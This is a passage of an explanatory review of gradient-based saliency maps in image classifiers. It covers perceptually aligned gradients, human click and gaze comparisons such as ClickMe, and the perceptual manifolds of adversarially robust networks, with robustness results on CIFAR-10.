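The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty had the cleanest gradient maps, and the anti-score-matching network had the noisiest. But the anti-score-matching network was more accurate than the score-matched one, so a clean map doesn't mean the classifier is accurate.

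The cleaner maps also did better in a removal test. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. Because the networks might differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, they repeated the test on a single standard ResNet, using each network's maps to choose the pixels. The ResNet kept more of its accuracy with maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than with its own gradient.

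This swap is a useful control, and its result casts doubt on using a removal score to measure faithfulness. A map made without using the standard network scored better than the map made from it. The borrowed map may have found pixels that matter to any good classifier, including this one, in which case it is the better guide to the effects of large changes. But smoother maps may also have kept larger patches of the object intact, which would help the network regardless of which features it relied on.

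The link with adversarial training was only a conjecture in this work. Srinivas and colleagues later offered a more direct explanation, that robust models ignore changes that move an input off the image manifold.

### Training for the look itself

If the clean look of a gradient map were unrelated to robustness, training a network to produce it should not make the network more robust. Earlier work had examined the opposite direction, whether robust networks have human-looking gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found such gradients in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, as well as by adversarial training.

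Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have such gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a term to the usual loss that compares the direction of each logit's gradient with a target direction $t_c(x)$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}} = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_c \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x S_c(x),\, t_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

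The simplest targets are directions from the image towards a representative of class $c$, which can be an arbitrary training image, the class average, or the most similar image from that class. A more elaborate target comes from a diffusion model, which estimates how to change the image to make it more typical of the class. The CIFAR-10 experiments used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

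| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under $\ell_2$ attack | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, one image as target | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, class average as target | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion target | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
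| ResNet-18, adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, class average as target | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion target | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Training for the gradient's direction made the networks more robust. Increasing $\lambda$ produced more human-looking changes and greater robustness. Adding the same term to adversarial training also improved resistance to both kinds of attack. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training with the diffusion target gave 65.96 per cent accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, compared with about 46 per cent for adversarial training.

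The class-average target helps to explain why this works when a logit shift would not. Let $r_c$ be the average image of class $c$. The target is $r_c - x$, which is exactly the gradient of

$$S_c(x) = -\tfrac12\|x - r_c\|^2.$$

A network with these logits picks the class whose average is nearest to the image. The $-x$ part of the gradient is the same for every class, so adding the same image-dependent term to every logit could produce it without changing any prediction. The $r_c$ part differs between classes, and a network can match it only by changing how it classifies. A nearest-average classifier would do badly on photographs, so training has to balance the target against the ordinary loss.

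The clean look goes together with a change in how the model responds to attacks, which suggests that it isn't mere decoration. These results don't show that the new maps are more faithful, because Ganz and colleagues tested robustness, not whether the highlighted pixels mattered. The term "human-looking" also needs care, because the targets came from training images and a diffusion model, and the researchers judged the resulting look by eye. Even an arbitrary training image as the target gave the ResNet considerable robustness.

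### Where people look and click

This field has long relied too heavily on visual inspection. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, noted that claims about robust vision models' alignment with humans rested mostly on visualisations, and called for formal verification. Recording which parts of an image people consider important can make the comparison less subjective.

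Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, did this with data from two online games. In each game, a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 ImageNet images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers almost 200,000. The ClickMe players' choices may therefore partly reflect what helps a network.

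The researchers used rank correlation to compare the gradient maps of 84 networks with the click maps. They divided each result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players, so 100 per cent means that a network agrees with people as much as they agree with one another. The network that agreed most with people on ClickMe, a DenseNet-121, reached only 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than this one, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network classified 85.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly but reached 22 per cent agreement.

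As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average click map, which mostly marks the centre, as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat it. Thirteen of the networks were trained to be robust to noise or adversarial examples, but the main results give no separate score for them. Any comparison of robust and standard networks would have to account for accuracy, since robust models are usually less accurate and less accurate networks often agreed more with people.

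Fel and colleagues interpreted low agreement as a sign that networks and people use different visual strategies, which assumes that the gradient maps are accurate. Someone who assumed instead that the networks rely on the object much as people do would conclude that the maps are inaccurate. The correlation alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, and neither does the pointing game.

A second experiment tested behaviour. The researchers revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as most important, and asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether the image contained an animal. They gave networks the same images. A standard vision transformer used the revealed features less efficiently than people did to make accurate decisions, and more accurate networks tended to match people less well here too.

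They then trained networks to match the ClickMe maps, a procedure they called the neural harmonizer. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy improved. It also came closer to people in the animal task, although the training did not target this. As in Ganz and colleagues' work, training the map changed the model's behaviour. Here the change also involved the parts of the image that the map was trained to mark, which is better evidence that the new map describes the model.

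*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on eye-tracking records of where people looked. The model's maps matched human gaze better than those of a control model trained on the same records paired with the wrong images, so the gain did not come just from learning people's general viewing habits. The gains were largest on images where people disagreed most about where to look.

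*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* used the gaze of bird experts to weight the perturbations in adversarial training. The original maps covered the whole bird, while experts looked mainly at parts such as the head. As the perturbation became stronger, the maps overlapped more with the experts' gaze. Both kinds of map would have passed if judged against a box around the bird, so whether a map counts as plausible depends on whose judgement is used.

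Some researchers still treat human attention as the correct answer. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) measures the "fidelity of model explanations" against eye-tracking maps. Like comparison with human-drawn boxes, this measures plausibility and can penalize a faithful map when the model relies on the background. This matters for robust models because the adversarially trained ResNets tested on RIVAL10 were less sensitive to the object, relative to its background, than standard ResNets.

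### What robust models accept as a horse

A gradient that looks sensible to people at one photograph may also be weak evidence of what the model recognises in other inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examined this by sampling a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was that confident.

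They estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy from the variances $\lambda_j$ along their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The dimension $d$ is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, but the real images of one class have an estimated dimension of about 10. For a standard network, the samples had a dimension of about 3,060, so the network accepts inputs that vary in almost every direction. For the most robust of the 18 networks, the dimension was about 250.

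Even when the networks' samples varied in fewer dimensions, those dimensions did not closely match the ones in which real images vary. The researchers took enough of the main directions of variation in real images to cover 90 per cent of the variance, then measured how closely the same number of main directions in each network's samples lined up with them. The overlap was about what chance would give for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

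The samples show some exceptions. A network that was 71 per cent accurate under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its samples had the fewest dimensions. Another network, which was 43 per cent accurate under attack, produced only what looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues displayed clean gradients from a robust CIFAR-10 model that was about as robust as this second network, with 42 per cent accuracy under a different attack with the same budget.

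These findings are compatible with those of Bordt and colleagues, who measured gradients at realistic images and found that about two thirds of the length of a robust model's gradient lay in the image manifold's tangent space. Salvatore and colleagues instead started from noise, which is unlike any training image. A robust model can respond sensibly to small changes in a photograph of a horse and still confidently classify a patch of static as a horse. Its gradient map of the photograph could look plausible and accurately show how the model responds to those small changes, but it would not reveal the model's error on static.
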